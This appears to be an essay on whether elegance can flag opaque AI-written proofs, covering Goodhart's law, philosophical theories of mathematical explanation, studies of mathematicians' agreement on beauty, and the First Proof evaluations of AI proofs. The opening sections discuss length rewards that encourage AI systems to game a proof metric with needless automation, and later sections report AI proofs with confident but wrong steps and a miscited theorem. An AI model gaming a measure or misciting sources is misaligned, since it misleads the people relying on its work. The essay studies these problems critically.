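A reward for having few tokens can easily favour a less informative proof. For example, the sum of two squares never leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, because an even square leaves remainder 0 and an odd square leaves remainder 1, so the sum can only leave 0, 1 or 2. This argument fully explains the result and takes several lines of Lean. But if the statement is about remainders, Lean can also prove it with the single word "decide", which makes the kernel try all 16 pairs of remainders. The one-word proof is shorter, but a reader learns from it only that the theorem is true. Gu and colleagues themselves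 list needlessly powerful automation among the faults of AI proofs, but a reward based on length encourages it whenever it saves tokens.

### Goodhart's law

Tao (2026) describes a general form of this problem in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. He lists several goals of mathematical research, such as solving problems, developing techniques, understanding the world and creating things of lasting beauty. Progress towards one used to bring progress towards the others, so mathematicians could measure one or two and assume the rest would follow. He thinks AI will break that connection, and cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

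Tao gives two reasons for expecting AI to make this worse. Generative models are designed to produce output that looks satisfactory, which makes them unusually good at doing well on a measure without achieving what it stands for. AI companies also have a financial incentive to achieve results they can quote, mostly on measures people already use.

When a person writes a short proof, its brevity is often evidence that the author understood the argument, because people usually shorten a proof by working out which steps matter and leaving out the rest. A program can shorten a proof just as much by trying thousands of variants and keeping the shorter ones that the proof assistant's kernel accepts, so the brevity of its proof is not evidence that anyone understood the argument.

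Tao finds that current AI systems write with nearly perfect grammar and formatting but often dwell on trivialities and hurry past the new part of an argument. He expects them to improve, and warns that a proof can also be "too slickly written", making routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

When people write up a proof, they usually leave traces of the parts they struggled with, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks it helps readers by showing them where to slow down. His example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through papers like it. If AI removes the friction along with the typos, the text may be "easy to read and hard to learn from".

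Tao's argument shows why a reader's impression of smoothness is poor evidence that the reader has learned anything. It also applies to the readable edition of the Riemann proof, whose documentation Claude wrote. One could object that Tao was a very unusual student and that many others must have given up on Bourgain's papers. Difficulty that comes from bad organisation isn't valuable in itself, and an AI system could mark the hard steps if asked.

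### When shortening helps

Shortening a proof can be one of the best ways to find its idea. After Will Sawin simplified OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture to use a single prime, people could more easily see that the gain came from raising the degree of the number field.

Sernau's removal of Vandiver's conjecture may turn out to be similar. A reader of the original code could reasonably have thought that this material helped explain why the theorem holds. The new version proves the theorem without it, so readers have one less thing to understand. Hilbert's advice about two proofs of the same theorem also applies here. A reader could learn more by comparing the long and short versions, and working out what each uses that the other doesn't, than by studying either alone.

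Tao also values simplification when it is part of the slow process by which mathematicians absorb a result. They restate it in its natural generality, connect it with related results and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this absorption the most valuable stage and the one that AI is least able to speed up.

These cases removed part of the argument itself, whereas the one-word proof about squares only shortened the text. Sawin removed primes that the construction didn't need. The word "decide" removed an explanation and left more computation to the kernel.

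A program can partly distinguish real simplification from hidden work by measuring how much effort a proof takes to check. If a shorter proof also takes less effort to check, its author probably removed real steps, as the compile times suggest for Sernau's version. If it takes more, the work has probably moved into an automated command. Gu and colleagues found examples of both, and they also ran their repeated shortening to reduce checking effort instead of length. A measure that combined length and checking effort would be harder to satisfy by hiding the work. A program could still satisfy it with a proof like EQP's, which is short, quick to check and hard to understand.

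## Whether elegant proofs explain

EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture is economical by almost any measure a program could apply, yet it doesn't show readers why the conjecture is true. A test for elegance could still work well if such proofs are rare, but it will let many opaque proofs through if they are common.

### The argument for the flag

The argument for using inelegance to flag opaque proofs is that explanatory proofs are elegant and elegant proofs are explanatory, so a proof that lacks elegance must also lack explanation. This conclusion follows from the first premise alone. The second premise supports inferring that a proof is explanatory because it is elegant.

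| Premise | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory proofs are elegant | Every proof the flag marks is opaque | The flag marks some proofs that explain (false alarms) |
| Elegant proofs are explanatory | The flag marks every opaque proof | The flag passes some opaque proofs (misses) |

The conclusion follows from the premise that explanatory proofs are elegant. It doesn't need the converse, that elegant proofs are explanatory. But without the converse, nobody can trust a proof to be explanatory just because it wasn't flagged.

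Elegance here has to mean either few assumptions, generality and economy, or whatever quality leads mathematicians to call a proof beautiful. If it also included insight, the test would be circular.

Both premises surely have exceptions, and even a few can make the flag unreliable. Suppose a collection holds 100 proofs that explain, 90 of them elegant, and 5 opaque proofs, none of them elegant. The flag marks the 15 inelegant proofs, and 10 of those are false alarms. False alarms would make up a much smaller share of the flagged proofs if most of the collection were opaque.

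### What insight could mean

Judging either premise requires some idea of what makes a proof explanatory. In the 1980s the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed that to explain is to unify, in mathematics as in science. *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs* (Lange, 2016) describes the proposal in terms of argument patterns, templates that many different arguments can follow. The best collection of patterns covers the most facts with the fewest patterns and puts the tightest limits on what counts as following one. Kitcher called this collection the "explanatory store", and on his account a proof explains if it follows a pattern in the store.

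Kitcher's account would suit the flag, because covering many facts with few patterns combines generality and economy, but brute-force calculation also covers many facts. One of Lange's examples is a theorem about isosceles trapezoids, four-sided figures with two parallel sides and a line of mirror symmetry through the midpoints of both. In the theorem's simplest case, the two diagonals are equally long. One can prove this by giving the corners coordinates and calculating both lengths. The same method proves a huge number of theorems in geometry, so its pattern presumably belongs in the store. But the calculation doesn't identify the reason the lengths are equal, which is that reflecting the figure in its line of symmetry swaps the diagonals.

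Lange also objects that people can often tell whether a proof explains by reading that proof alone. On Kitcher's account they would have to know what other theorems the same pattern proves.

Lange's own account starts from a salient, or striking, feature of a theorem. In an example he takes from the mathematician Paul Zeitz, someone picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability p, and tosses it 2,000 times. The chance of exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2001, the same as for any other number of heads from 0 to 2,000.

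Two tosses are enough to compare the proofs. The chance of two heads is p², of one head 2p(1 − p), and of no heads (1 − p)². Using integration to average each expression over all values of p gives 1/3. This proves the result, but it looks like a coincidence that three different expressions have the same average.

The other proof replaces each toss with its own random number between 0 and 1, which counts as heads if it is less than p. This gives three random numbers, p and one for each toss. Since all three are drawn the same way, p is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle one or the largest. These cases give no heads, one head and two heads, respectively. With 2,000 tosses there are 2,001 numbers, and p is equally likely to hold any position among them when they are put in order.

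The result's salient feature is its symmetry, since every outcome has the same chance. The second proof derives this from a symmetry in the setup, where every place in the order has the same chance. On Lange's account, a proof explains a result when it exploits the same kind of feature in the problem that is salient in the result.

The feature need not be a symmetry. For example, typing the three digits in any row, column or main diagonal of a calculator keypad, starting from either end, and then typing them in reverse gives a number divisible by 37, such as 123321 or 951159. Checking all sixteen such numbers one at a time proves this but makes it look like a coincidence. A better proof uses the fact that the three digits are evenly spaced, so they can be written as a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then 1221(91a + 10d), and 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37. The striking feature here is that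 one fact covers all sixteen numbers, and the better proof treats them all alike.

Lange accepts that some facts have no explanation. The decimal expansion of e begins 2.718281828, and mathematicians regard the early repetition of 1828 as a coincidence. Any proof that these digits are correct would leave the repetition unexplained, because there is no explanation to give. So when a reader can't find the reason for a result in its proof, the result may not have one.

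A difficulty with Lange's account is that a proof can exploit the right feature without readers being able to see it. Someone could write out the symmetry argument about the coin in Lean and bury it in a million lines of needless detail. The proof would still rely on the symmetry, so it would presumably still explain in Lange's sense, but it would be opaque.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises a related problem. The result is striking because the zeros lie on a line of symmetry, and the last step of the proof does use that symmetry, according to the RH atlas's outline. But this step is familiar, and experts want an explanation of the bound on sums over primes in the first step. Lange could reply that proofs exploit a striking feature to varying degrees, and that this one exploits the symmetry only a little.

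Intellectual Mathematics' *Critique of Lange's theory of explanation* agrees with Lange that brute-force calculations don't illuminate, but attributes the difference between them and illuminating proofs to "cognisability", or how well a mind can take the proof in. By this definition, whether a proof explains depends partly on the reader.

Resnik and Kushner, who had objected to Steiner's theory, went further and held that a proof is explanatory for an audience if it is the kind of proof that audience wants. Lange answers that someone who wanted to see all sixteen calculator numbers checked individually would get that proof and still not know why 37 divides every one.

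Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía Ramos gave a more demanding version in "Functional Explanation in Mathematics" (2021), suggesting that an explanation is whatever produces understanding in the right circumstances. Kitcher's unification, Lange's salient features and Steiner's characterising properties would then make a proof more likely to produce understanding, but would not define explanation. This would explain why each of those accounts fits some examples well and fails on others. Inglis and Mejía Ramos's account is also the closest of these to the definition of an opaque proof, which likewise depends on what readers can learn.

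The main weakness of defining explanation by understanding is that a proof can produce understanding of the wrong thing. A student who works through the integral for 2,000 coin tosses may learn a lot about integration, but not why all the outcomes are equally likely. The definition therefore has to specify understanding of why the theorem is true, and then it relies on the notion it was meant to define. Whether a proof explains might also vary from reader to reader, but this is less of a worry, at least among experts. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues asked 38 mathematicians to compare proofs of one proposition, and the mathematicians agreed closely about which ones explain.

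### Zagier's one-sentence proof

Don Zagier's famous one-sentence proof from 1990 is a hard case for the premise that elegant proofs are explanatory. It proves that every prime of the form 4k + 1 is a sum of two squares, which Pierre de Fermat had stated in the seventeenth century. For example, 5 = 1 + 4, 13 = 9 + 4 and 17 = 16 + 1.

The proof relies on involutions, which are maps that return every member of a set to itself when applied twice. An involution on a finite set swaps the members in pairs, except for any it leaves fixed. A set with an odd number of members must therefore have at least one fixed member, and a set with exactly one fixed member must have an odd number of members.

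Zagier considers all triples (x, y, z) of positive whole numbers with x² + 4yz = p. For p = 13 there are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). He then defines a map on them:

- If x < y − z, the triple goes to (x + 2z, z, y − x − z).
- If y − z < x < 2y, it goes to (2y − x, y, x − y + z).
- If x > 2y, it goes to (x − 2y, x − y + z, y).

The only other map he needs swaps y and z.

| Triple | Zagier's map gives | Swapping y and z gives |
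|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 3), fixed | (1, 3, 1) |
| (1, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |
| (3, 1, 1) | (1, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 1), fixed |

Zagier's map fixes exactly one triple, so the number of triples is odd. (We could count them for p = 13, but the argument has to work for every p.) Since the number is odd, the swap must fix a triple too. A triple that doesn't change when y and z trade places has y = z, so p = x² + 4y² = x² + (2y)². For p = 13, the swap fixes (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

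This proof does very well by the measurable criteria. It assumes only basic facts about whole numbers and counting. It fits in one sentence, though partly because Zagier left the checking to the reader. The method also generalises. *Formal verification of Zagier's one-sentence proof* (Dubach and Mühlböck, 2021) includes a proof of the same form that every prime of the form 8k + 3 is a square plus twice a square, as in 11 = 3² + 2·1².

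Many readers still finish the proof without understanding why the map undoes itself. They can confirm that it does by substituting each line into the others, but the three formulas seem to come from nowhere. Dubach and Mühlböck note that it isn't clear at first how anyone would think of such a map, or why it should be an involution.

A picture supplies the missing idea. Dubach and Mühlböck trace it to a later paper by A. Spivak. Draw a square of side x, and place four y-by-z rectangles around it like the sails of a windmill, each with its side of length y along the square. The total area is x² + 4yz, so every triple gives a windmill of area p. For p = 13, two of the windmills look like this, with S for the central square and a number for each rectangle:

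```
  (1, 3, 1)         (3, 1, 1)

  . 1 . . .         . 1 . . .
  . 1 2 2 2         . S S S 2
  . 1 S 3 .         . S S S .
  4 4 4 3 .         4 S S S .
  . . . 3 .         . . . 3 .
```

The two windmills have the same outline but cut it up differently. Zagier's map switches between the two, so applying it twice restores the original. Its three formulas only record how the lengths change, depending on how y compares with x and z.

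The remaining triple, (1, 1, 3), gives a cross with one central square and four arms of length 3. Only one windmill fits that outline, so the map leaves it fixed. In general, this happens only when x = y. The area is then x(x + 4z), and since p is prime, x must be 1. Then 1 + 4z = p, which has exactly one solution because p has the form 4k + 1. The picture therefore also shows where the proof uses each fact about p.

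An algorithm in *Windmills of the minds* (2021) also makes the existence of a triple fixed by the swap less mysterious. It starts from the cross, swaps y and z, applies Zagier's map, and keeps alternating. For p = 13 this leads from (1, 1, 3) to (1, 3, 1) and then to (3, 1, 1), where swapping y and z changes nothing. There are only finitely many triples, and the chain can't loop back on itself because each map can be undone, so it has to stop at a triple that the swap leaves fixed.

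Dubach and Mühlböck's formal proof, written in Coq, does not use the windmills. Coq applies the map twice, works through the nine possible combinations of formulas, and confirms or rules out each one by algebra. The only trace of the picture is the name "area", which Dubach and Mühlböck gave to the quantity x² + 4yz. Someone who had only the formal proof would have to invent the windmills to understand the map. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find the idea behind an AI-generated proof by reading its code, because the code may not contain it.

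### A longer proof that teaches more

The windmills explain why Zagier's map works, but a reader may still wonder what is special about primes of the form 4k + 1. An older proof answers this better using the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1.

For every prime p of the form 4k + 1, some square is 1 less than a multiple of p. For 13, one such square is 25, because 5² + 1 = 26 = 2 × 13. In the Gaussian integers, 26 also factors as (5 + i)(5 − i). So 13 divides this product, but it divides neither factor, because the real and imaginary parts of any multiple of 13 are both divisible by 13. A prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, so 13 is not prime in the Gaussian integers. It factors as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), which multiplies out to 3² + 2². By the same argument, every prime of the form 4k + 1 can be written as a² + b².

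The number 7, by contrast, has the form 4k + 3. No square is 1 less than a multiple of 7, so 7 stays prime among the Gaussian integers. A reader of this proof learns that a prime is a sum of two squares exactly when it factors in the Gaussian integers, and that whether it factors depends on its remainder on division by 4.

This proof is longer when written out in full because it first has to show that Gaussian primes obey the rule about dividing products, which requires a theory of division with remainder for Gaussian integers. Dubach and Mühlböck note that an earlier formal proof by Laurent Théry took this route and needed more lines of code than theirs, but they call the technique "more robust and canonical". It has also proved useful in OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which depends on primes that split in the same way in number fields of much higher degree.

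A flag based on proof length and required theory would mark the Gaussian proof but not Zagier's. Both results would mislead a reader looking for an explanation. Few mathematicians would call the Gaussian proof ugly, however, so the example is stronger evidence against these measurable criteria than against mathematicians' taste.

The proof about calculator numbers is a plainer case. It does little more than expand and regroup an expression, yet it explains why 37 always divides the result. Lange allows that even a brute-force proof can explain a theorem whose striking feature is that it covers every case, since brute force may treat all the cases alike.

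The philosopher Yehuda Rav argued in 1999 that proofs are valuable mostly for reasons other than certifying theorems. He imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that instantly answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) explains that Rav thought mathematicians with such a machine would still need proofs, because proofs carry methods, concepts and connections to other problems. This view also gives mathematicians a reason to look for a second proof of a theorem they already know is true. Any proof of Fermat's theorem establishes the answer PYTHIAGORA would give, but only the Gaussian proof would lead a reader towards number fields.

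Enayat adds that Rav's machine now looks modest because AI systems supply proofs as well as answers. He expects certified proofs to become abundant while understanding and transferable methods lag behind.

### Whether beauty is the same as enlightenment

Mathematicians' judgements of beauty might be a better flag for opaque proofs than counts of lines or assumptions. How much better depends on what the judgements are about. Gian-Carlo Rota, who taught mathematics and philosophy at MIT, thought they were about understanding, and that a mathematician who calls a proof beautiful really means that it is enlightening. In a 1997 article, he called all talk of mathematical beauty "a copout from confronting the logic of enlightenment" (quoted in Dutilh Novaes, 2015, *The beauty (?) of mathematical proofs*). He suggested that mathematicians avoid talking about enlightenment because it is messy and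 they prefer to describe mathematics as if it were a mechanism.

If Rota was right, beautiful proofs are the same as explanatory ones, and both premises of the argument for the flag are true of beauty. But a flag based on beauty would then be circular, because readers would have to find a proof enlightening before they could call it beautiful.

Some of Rota's other remarks are hard to reconcile with his claim. In *Indiscrete Thoughts* (1996), he wrote that the most common case of beauty in mathematics is one brilliant step in an otherwise undistinguished proof. A reader could admire such a step and learn little from the rest. He also thought nobody could find a beautiful proof of a theorem that isn't beautiful. If beauty simply meant enlightenment, nobody could find an enlightening proof of such a theorem either, and it is hard to see why not.

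The philosopher Cain Todd raised a broader doubt in *Unmasking the truth beneath the beauty* (2008), arguing that many and perhaps all supposedly aesthetic judgements in science and mathematics are "masked" epistemic judgements, that is, about how well something serves knowledge. *Fitting Feelings and Elegant Proofs* gives some of the evidence. Nobody seems to call a proof clumsy because it is symmetrical, though a critic can call a painting dull for that reason. Mathematicians also praise proofs in a narrow vocabulary, mostly for qualities such as simplicity and depth that are useful for knowledge anyway.

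Todd's doubt gives the flag less support than Rota's claim would. A proof can contribute to knowledge by being precise, surprising or useful for other problems, without showing why its theorem holds. If "beautiful" is general praise for any of these qualities, an opaque proof could be called beautiful. *Fitting Feelings and Elegant Proofs* goes on to offer a compromise, in which the feelings behind these judgements are both aesthetic and epistemic.

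The historian of mathematics Viktor Blåsjö sides with Rota against philosophers who try to reduce beauty to objective properties such as symmetry or simplicity. His *A Definition of Mathematical Beauty and Its History* defines a beautiful proof as one that the mind can grasp as a whole while seeing the role of every detail. Zagier's sentence probably fails this definition without the windmills and comes much closer to meeting it with them. The definition ties beauty closely to understanding, but readers can't use it, or Rota's, to recognise beauty in a proof they can't follow.

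The philosopher James McAllister proposed that scientists come to see beauty in whatever features their successful theories have had. If mathematicians' taste worked the same way, then after a few decades of successful AI proofs they might admire proofs that look ugly today. Blåsjö (2018), in *Mathematicians Versus Philosophers in Recent Work on Mathematical Beauty*, rejects McAllister's account and finds the historical evidence for it weak. For instance, Ptolemy's astronomy was successful for centuries, but Copernicus still objected to the device Ptolemy used to let planets move at uneven speeds.

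Lange conjectures that all explanatory proofs are beautiful, "or, at least, not ugly", because the feature that makes a proof explanatory also makes it attractive. He doesn't think every beautiful proof is explanatory, partly because some theorems have no striking feature to explain but may still have beautiful proofs. If he is right, flagging ugly proofs as opaque would raise no false alarms but could miss opaque proofs that aren't ugly.

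Lange's conjecture fits one of his examples, Morley's theorem, well. If you divide each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, the two dividing lines nearest each side meet at a point, and the three points form an equilateral triangle. Lange considers the theorem beautiful but says that nobody has found a proof that is either beautiful or explanatory. Some readers would make an exception for John Conway's short proof, which starts from the equilateral triangle and builds the outer triangle around it. As with Zagier's proof, the reader has to take the choice of pieces on trust until they fit together perfectly.

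Lange accepts that explanatory proofs tend to be beautiful, but the philosopher Marcus Giaquinto (2016), in *Mathematical Proofs*, argues that there is reason to doubt this. Giaquinto also finds too little reason either to believe or to disbelieve that beautiful proofs tend to explain. Lange and Giaquinto therefore disagree about false alarms, and neither gives any assurance against misses.

*When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely understand it)* (Inglis, 2026) describes an experiment that tested Rota's claim more directly. Inglis and George Kinnear asked second-year mathematics students to read Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every real number between 0 and 1. The students rated the proof with words such as "striking" and "profound", and said how well they understood it. They also took a comprehension test and wrote a summary of the key ideas, which experts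 judged.

Students were more likely to find the proof beautiful if they felt they understood it, but not if they did better on the test or the summary, even though those two scores correlated with each other and with the students' wider results. If beauty were just another word for enlightenment, it should have correlated with real understanding as well as the feeling of it. But Rota was writing about experienced mathematicians, who may be better than second-year students at telling when they have understood something.

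## Whether mathematicians agree about elegance

A flag based on mathematicians' judgements of elegance only works if those judgements largely agree. If half of all experts would call a proof elegant and half wouldn't, whether it is flagged depends on who reads it.

Researchers measure agreement mainly by looking at how widely individual opinions of a proof are spread, or by splitting the judges at random into two groups and checking whether the groups' overall rankings of the proofs match. These methods can give very different impressions of the same people. Suppose that 70 out of 100 mathematicians prefer one proof to another. A majority of almost any random half will prefer that proof, so the two halves will almost always agree. But two mathematicians picked at random will agree only about 58% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. A large panel's judgment can therefore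 be reliable even if a single reader's isn't.

### Which words go with "beautiful"

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed. Participants rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it, on a five-point scale. The ratings show which adjectives mathematicians tend to apply together, but they can't show whether two people would agree about the same proof, because each participant chose their own.

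| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| insightful | 0.53 |
| efficient | 0.33 |
| explanatory | 0.20 |
| general | 0.12 |
| minimal | 0.12 |
| simple | 0.08 |
| ugly | −0.48 |

The adjectives closest to the criteria of few assumptions, generality and economy are probably "minimal", "general" and "simple", and they have almost no correlation with "beautiful". With 80 adjectives to compare, correlations that small could easily be due to chance. The lack of a clear relation would surprise many mathematicians. Michael Atiyah called elegance and simplicity more or less synonymous, but "elegant" and "simple" had a correlation of only 0.15. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that simple proofs are easier to remember, so people who want an example of a beautiful proof tend to think of a simple one.

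The adjectives match the criteria only loosely, since a reader might call a proof "minimal" because it is short. Even so, a program that flagged long proofs with many assumptions would probably pick quite different ones than a mathematician who flagged ugly proofs.

The correlation with "enlightening" fits Rota's view that beauty is really enlightenment, but the much weaker correlation with "explanatory" doesn't. Participants were more likely to call a proof explanatory if they also found it useful, precise and not intricate. They may have used "enlightening" to praise an idea and "explanatory" to praise clear writing, in which case a proof could easily deserve one word and not the other.

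### Ratings of a single proof

Inglis and Aberdein (2014) tested agreement directly in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* by asking 112 mathematicians to rate the same proof. They took it from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, where Aigner and Ziegler call it "simply the best". It proves the Sylvester–Gallai theorem: if finitely many points in a plane don't all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them.

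The proof pairs every line through at least two of the points with every point not on that line, and picks the pair that is closest together. The claim is that the line in this pair contains only two of the points. For example, suppose the line is the x-axis and the point is (0, 3), at distance 3. If the x-axis contained three of the points, at least two would be on the same side of (0, 0), or one would be at (0, 0). Suppose two of them are (1, 0) and (4, 0). The line through (0, 3) and (4, 0) is only 1.8 from (1, 0), so the original pair wasn't the closest. The same contradiction arises wherever the points are.

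Participants rated the proof on 20 adjectives. Four of them ("ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking") made up an aesthetics score from 4 to 20, with a midpoint of 12. Of the mathematicians, 31.5% scored the proof above the midpoint and 60.4% below it. Scores for intricacy, precision and usefulness also varied widely.

Inglis and Aberdein sorted the participants into three groups by how they rated the proof. The largest group, with 51 people, thought it beautiful, precise and useful. Another 25 thought it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and 36 gave it low scores for everything. Ratings weren't predicted by career stage or by whether someone worked in pure or applied mathematics, so the designers of an elegance flag couldn't get consistent verdicts just by choosing judges from one field or level of seniority.

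The 20 adjectives did not include "beautiful" or "elegant," which weakens the aesthetics score. A reader could find this short argument very elegant without thinking it profound. The study may therefore underestimate how many mathematicians admired the proof, but that wouldn't explain why they differed so much.

Inglis and Aberdein later used the same proof in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?* to test whether reputation affects these ratings. They analysed responses from 194 mathematicians, about half of whom saw a note saying the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Pure mathematicians who saw the note gave the proof an average aesthetics score of 12.7, compared with 10.6 for those who didn't. The note made no detectable difference to applied mathematicians and statisticians, perhaps because Erdős's idea of a divine Book is less well known in their fields. Opinions again varied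 widely.

Inglis and Aberdein think this could explain why mathematicians believe they share a sense of beauty. They hear what their colleagues admire, and their own judgements shift to match. The experiment also gives a reason to hide a proof's author from anyone judging it. A single line naming a book moved the average rating from below the midpoint to above it, so a line naming an AI system might change ratings too, though the experiment didn't test that.

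### Comparing proofs

Mathematicians agree much more when they compare proofs. Mejía Ramos and colleagues used nine proofs that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Moving everything to one side gives x³ − 6x² + 9x − 4 = 0, which factors as (x − 1)²(x − 4) = 0. One proof simply states the factorisation, and another finds it step by step. Others use a contradiction, a Taylor series or a picture of a box with sides x − 1, x − 1 and x − 4.

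Each of 38 mathematicians, 16 in Auckland and 22 at Rutgers, saw 20 pairs of these arguments and chose the one in each pair that better explained why the result holds. Mejía Ramos and colleagues calculated a rating for each argument from the 760 choices. They then repeatedly split the mathematicians into random halves and calculated separate ratings from each half, which had an average correlation of 0.95. The correlation between the Auckland and Rutgers ratings was 0.91.

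These figures measure the agreement of groups, like the majorities in the example with 100 mathematicians, and are less informative about individuals. The earlier studies reported the spread of individual scores, so part of the contrast comes from what the researchers chose to calculate. Comparing proofs is probably also easier than rating them. Two people may agree that one proof is more explanatory than another but have different standards for calling a proof explanatory, just as they can agree which of two rooms is warmer without being able to guess either temperature.

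The judges could also have agreed more because the question was about explanation instead of beauty. *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence against this. British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates made paired comparisons of beauty, and their judgments agreed within and between the groups.

| | Rating one proof | Making comparisons |
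|---|---|---|
| Beauty | Wide disagreement (Inglis and Aberdein) | Agreement (Sa and colleagues) |
| Explanation | Not tested | Agreement (Mejía Ramos and colleagues) |

A study's method therefore seems to matter more than its question, although nobody in these studies asked many mathematicians to rate how well a single proof explains. Sa concludes in a doctoral thesis that mathematicians generally agree about which objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about why. A panel may find it easier to rank proofs by elegance than to write a checklist for it.

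People without mathematical training also agree a little. In *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, Johnson and Steinerberger (2019) had 300 laypeople read four short mathematical arguments and rate how similar each one was to four landscape paintings. Participants matched a given argument with the same painting more often than chance would predict, and a version with classical music gave a similar result. But Inglis and Aberdein point out that no more than 37% of participants chose the most popular match for any argument, when guessing would give 25%. This is evidence of some shared intuition, but the agreement is far too weak for elegance to serve as a flag.

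### What these studies leave out

The proofs in these experiments were written by people, and the readers could follow them, so the results are a poor guide to how experts would judge 17 million lines of Lean. Mejía Ramos and colleagues say that if judgements of how well a proof explains a result depend on what the reader understands, mathematicians should agree less about complex or specialised proofs than about proofs about a cubic equation. They leave that question for future research.

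Two of the nine proofs in the study by Mejía Ramos and colleagues use the same argument, but one is in ordinary prose and the other is in two columns with much more detail. Judges strongly preferred the prose version, even though they were told to ignore how a particular audience might receive the proofs. Based on the ratings, it would win a direct comparison about 85% of the time. The researchers suspect that the extra detail gets in the way of readers who don't need it. AI systems often spell out trivial steps, so a panel might mark down an AI proof for its writing even when its argument is illuminating.

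Unfamiliarity could count against AI proofs too. Sa and colleagues describe an experiment by Hayn-Leichsenring and colleagues in which students sorted 64 equations by beauty and tended to prefer the ones they already knew. If the same is true of proofs, experts would find a new kind of argument less elegant on first reading than after they got used to it.

Paired comparisons have a more basic limitation as a test for opacity. They need a second proof of the same theorem, or at least a comparable proof, and a newly solved problem often has only one. They also produce only a ranking, so a panel comparing two proofs would still rank one higher even if both were opaque.

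### First Proof in February

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. Unlike the psychological studies, it offers experts' opinions of machine-written proofs in their own fields. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the organisers posted the first ten problems on 5 February 2026 and released their own solutions about a week later. In the organisers' own trials, AI models produced confident-sounding proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. Companies and amateurs also submitted proofs, some with human help, and nobody graded them formally.

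Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the team, told Howlett that the correct AI solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", whereas he and his colleagues were trying to build 21st-century mathematics. He presumably meant that the solutions relied more on old-fashioned calculation than on modern concepts.

Nikhil Srivastava, another organiser, reacted more strongly to a correct AI proof of the problem he had contributed. Orzel's *Beauty Is a Trap?* describes a public lecture in which Srivastava said the proof "repulsed" him. He and his students had solved the problem by restating it using a different kind of mathematical object, after which the rest followed almost inevitably. His response to the steps of the AI proof was "Yes, you can do that, but why?" Each step was valid and reasonable, but together they did not form a coherent story.

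That complaint is very close to the definition of an opaque proof, so the AI proof seems to have been both ugly and opaque. But Srivastava was comparing it with his own proof, which he already understood and liked. A mathematician who had never seen the human proof might have been less repelled by the AI's, or might have found the story that he missed.

### First Proof in June

The organisers ran the second round themselves, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. They gave four AI systems ten new problems and 24 hours to solve them without human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, at UCLA and at Princeton built the other three, which call public AI models repeatedly and check their answers. Thirty expert mathematicians refereed the solutions, with two or three assigned to each. They knew that an AI had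 written each solution, but not which system.

The editors then graded the 39 solutions (a technical fault prevented one more). They judged 5 essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. The first two grades counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, solved six.

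These grades hardly measure elegance, because the organisers told referees to give at least "minor revisions" to any correct and comprehensible solution, however bad its exposition or citations. The referees' views on the quality of the proofs appear only in their comments.

| Solution | Grade | Referees' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 6, UCLA | Essentially flawless | Unmotivated, and "quite difficult to check line-by-line" |
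| Problem 6, ChatGPT | Essentially flawless | The human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out" |
| Problem 7, ETH Zurich and Aarhus | Essentially flawless | Close to what a mathematician would write |
| Problem 7, UCLA | Minor revisions | Correct, but far too long and not publishable as written |
| Problem 1, ChatGPT | Minor revisions | Perhaps better written than a typical human proof, but missing essential citations |
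| Problem 8, ChatGPT | Reject | Lucid and readable, but missing its most important step |

Referees complained that roughly half of the 17 passing solutions were badly written, hard to follow or short on conceptual explanation. Both solutions to Problem 6 received the highest grade but also some of the most damaging comments about insight. The rejected solution to Problem 8 shows that a well-written proof can also be wrong. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 4 would do well on brevity, because it deduces the answer at once from a cited theorem that matches the problem, but that theorem doesn't appear in the cited paper.

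The referees repeatedly found that AI solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed through the hardest ones. UCLA's solution to Problem 9, for instance, includes an explanation of why (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. A rushed step may be where the error is in a rejected proof, and it is often the step that readers of a correct proof most need explained.

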